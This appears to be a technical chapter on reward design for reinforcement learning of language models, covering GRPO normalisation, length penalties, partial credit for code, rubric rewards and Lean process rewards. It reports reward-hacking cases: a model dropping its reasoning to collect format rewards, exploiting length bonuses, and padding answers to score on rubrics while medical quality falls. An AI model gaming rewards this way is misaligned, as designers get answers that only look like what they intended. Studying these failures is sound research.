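GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, whether they are all right or all wrong. Adding 5 to every answer's reward has no effect, because the average also rises by 5, but a bonus for every token would still favour long answers. Adding a constant can disrupt PPO by making its value estimates inaccurate, but GRPO doesn't use value estimates.

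The last row of the table is the most troublesome. All four answers are wrong, and one has earned 0.01 for neat formatting. Dividing by the tiny spread in rewards inflates that difference until the neat answer gets as much encouragement as the only correct answer in a group would. A designer may have set the bonus at a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer to limit its influence, but the algorithm removes that limit whenever all the answers are right or all are wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes this effect with length rewards, which can encourage wrong answers for being short, so its experiments use plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

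*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division can determine whether shaping works. It trained language-model agents with an extra reward for changes in how well they predicted what would happen next. Training collapsed under GRPO and a related method that also divides by the spread within a group. With the same reward, training did not collapse under PPO or under RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread. Training also did not collapse under a fifth algorithm, which divides by the spread of a whole batch of questions, but this was tested in only one run. A designer could not have predicted from the reward function alone which of these runs would fail.

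Adding several rewards together before normalising them can also hide differences between them. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 2 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1. An answer that is both correct and well formatted is then reinforced no more strongly than one that is only well formatted. *GDPO* (2026) preserves the distinction by normalising each reward separately before combining them.

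### Dividing by spread and by length

Even with a plain outcome reward, GRPO's arithmetic affects what the model learns. Liu and colleagues identified two biases, one of which comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. This gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division multiplies differences in reward by 3, compared with only 2 if half are correct.

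The other bias arises because the original GRPO later divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets −0.0058, and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short answers among the correct ones.

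When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, the answers grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. In their experiments with a smaller model, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. They then removed both divisions from GRPO and called the new version Dr. GRPO. It kept answer length under control and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

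They also found the length bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published PPO formula does not include this division. As with reward clipping, a designer could study the reward function and the formula and still miss the problem.

*Cliff* (2026), by contrast, calculates that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones, so the model cannot gain from length alone. The two analyses probably describe different versions of the algorithm. The calculation in *Cliff* holds if every token counts equally, which is the case when the program does not divide by the length of each answer. Developers now call both versions GRPO, so a designer has to check the code to know which analysis applies.

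### Rewards for length and format

Long answers take more compute to produce, so designers often penalise them. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tests a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cancelled the whole reward at 16,000. The model's reasoning shrank to an average of about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began. Its accuracy was 20.9%, lower than both the 24.6% it reached when trained without the penalty and the 22.8% it had before any reinforcement learning.

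Counting tokens is a weak measure because it uses little knowledge of the task. *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out that such a count penalises the reasoning a hard problem needs as much as it penalises rambling. The paper's method instead looks for signs that the model keeps changing its answer.

Some designers multiply the reward by γ once for each token of reasoning, which brings back the discount factor as a length penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) explains that the effect depends on whether the discount is applied before or after GRPO's normalisation. Suppose γ is 0.9999 and all four answers in a group are correct. Three use 1,000 tokens of reasoning each and earn 0.905, while the fourth uses 1,100 and earns 0.896. If the discount is applied before normalisation, the longer answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group, even though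 the designer meant to express only a mild preference for brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties under GRPO often cause a sudden drop in both length and accuracy.

Bonuses for longer reasoning have the opposite problem. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) found that models could exploit such a bonus early in training and never recover. Its revised reward gives half the bonus at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, so the model lengthens its answers gradually and earns no extra bonus beyond that threshold.

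The right length term also depends on the other rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing with ordinary GRPO. With a reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable. Combining that reward with a length penalty kept the length steady.

A format reward, which a model earns by putting its answer where a program can find it, can't ensure that the model reasons first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the nine tokens it needed to collect both rewards. Its reward returned to roughly its earlier level, but the designers considered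 this a failure because they had also wanted reasoning, which the rewards did not require.

### Partial credit for programs

A program that passes nine tests out of ten can be given a reward of 0.9, on the assumption that it is nearly right. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this partial credit with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They kept all other settings the same and had the model write 16 programs for each problem. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed every test and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

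| Model and algorithm | Single attempt, all or nothing | Single attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all or nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

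Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these comparisons, but the advantage faded. By the end of training, it made little difference to success on single attempts in three of the four cases, and in all four it slightly reduced the number of problems solved within 16 attempts. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not help, nor did switching to the all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through training.

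The rewards were denser. Of the groups in which rewards differed, more than three quarters contained at least three different values. But programs that passed more tests were not reliably closer to being correct. In one problem, the program had to calculate, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. One attempt used a slow method with enormous numbers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another took a better approach but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests. Training with partial credit made attempts like the first more likely and attempts like the second less likely, although the second needed only a small correction.

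To see how common this was, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which the model had not yet written a fully correct program. They used another language model to judge which failed attempts were close to a correct solution and which were on the wrong track. In 57% of the problems, training encouraged at least one attempt on the wrong track while discouraging one that was close. The updates largely cancelled out and barely changed the probability of a known correct program. Partial credit should have helped most on these problems, because the all-or-nothing reward gave no signal.

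### Checklists

For open-ended questions such as requests for medical advice, no program can check the answer. Developers often instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria the answer meets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

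Because the reward is a sum, an answer can make up for a missing decision with easy points. The researchers edited answers from the untrained model to see how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it. Since this test needed only the untrained model's answers, they could have found the fault before training.

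Making answers 42% shorter did not restore the physicians' score. The score recovered about a third of its loss when the same criteria were grouped and the model earned points only for meeting every criterion in a group. Suppose a group is worth one point and has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets the hard one 10% of the time and each of the two easy ones half the time. If each criterion earns points separately, always meeting one of the easy criteria would raise the group's expected score by 0.17. If the model has to meet all three to earn the point, the same improvement would raise the expected score by only 0.025, and the model has more to gain from always meeting the hard one.

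The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so doctors might rate the answers differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the entire reward to zero if an answer fails a single essential criterion. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which criteria are essential.

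### Steps that a program can check

Process rewards for mathematical proofs don't have to rely on a neural network's guesses. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with software that checks them. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, and if the proof fails, Lean reports where. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports as rewards.

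Every tactic in a successful proof receives 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error receives −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all those after it receive −0.1. The program subtracts the group's success rate from these numbers and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic, which normally names the command.

The table shows the share of problems that one model solved within 64 attempts on two sets of theorems.

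| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

On MiniF2F, the combination did best. On ProofNet, it solved 18.6% of the problems at 32 attempts, compared with 17.4% for the whole-proof reward, but it made no difference at 64 attempts. Results for a second model were similar, with gains of about one percentage point or less over the whole-proof reward.

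It is less clear that the information about individual steps caused these gains. Suppose one proof in a group of four succeeds. In a failed proof, the first token of a tactic gets −0.88 if the tactic comes before the error and −0.93 if it does not. The difference between valid and invalid steps is small, but the first token of every tactic is penalized considerably more than the tokens around it. When Kim and Yun gave all the tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, the model still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F and 18.1% of ProofNet, so some of the benefit may come from concentrating on the tokens that choose a tactic. The step rewards matter more when all four proofs fail, because the model then learns nothing from the whole-proof reward.

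The method avoids the padding that ruined the summed step scores because each tactic's reward affects only that tactic, much as Knox and Stone's agent considered only immediate approval. Kim and Yun report that adding in the rewards of later tactics made training unstable. They relate their scheme, only as an approximation, to a potential equal to the chance that the proof so far can be completed. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion.

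Even an exact checker has settings that change the reward, such as the time limit for checking each proof. In Lean, this limit was set to 15 seconds. With a limit of 5 seconds, many sound proofs timed out and counted as failures, and this setting gave the worst results of the four limits tested. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, perhaps because they favoured shorter proofs.

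### Outcome rewards or process rewards?

The case for rewarding only the outcome is that the reward measures success at the task itself and leaves the model little to exploit. In these experiments, partial credit for programs did no better than rewarding only the outcome, and carefully bounded step scores improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, can't distinguish a derived answer from a lucky one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking. It suggests that training on final answers may encourage this, since a correct guess earns as much reward as a proper solution and giving up earns none. The paper presents this as a conjecture and does not test it by training models. If the conjecture is right, designers who care about the method will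 have to reward the method itself.

The other argument for process rewards is that the model may never succeed. Language models start with a great advantage over the random agent in the maze because they have already learned a lot from text. Liu and colleagues found that all the models they tested could solve some mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. How much help a model needs depends on its success rate. If a model answers a question 16 times, with a 10% chance of success each time, it has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at a success rate of 0.1%.

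An outcome reward is therefore nearly useless for the hardest questions. A good process reward would be most valuable for these questions, but they also give the designer the fewest correct answers to check it against. Generating more answers per question is safer when there is enough compute. At a success rate of 1%, generating 256 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 92%. This takes 16 times as much compute but requires no change to the reward.
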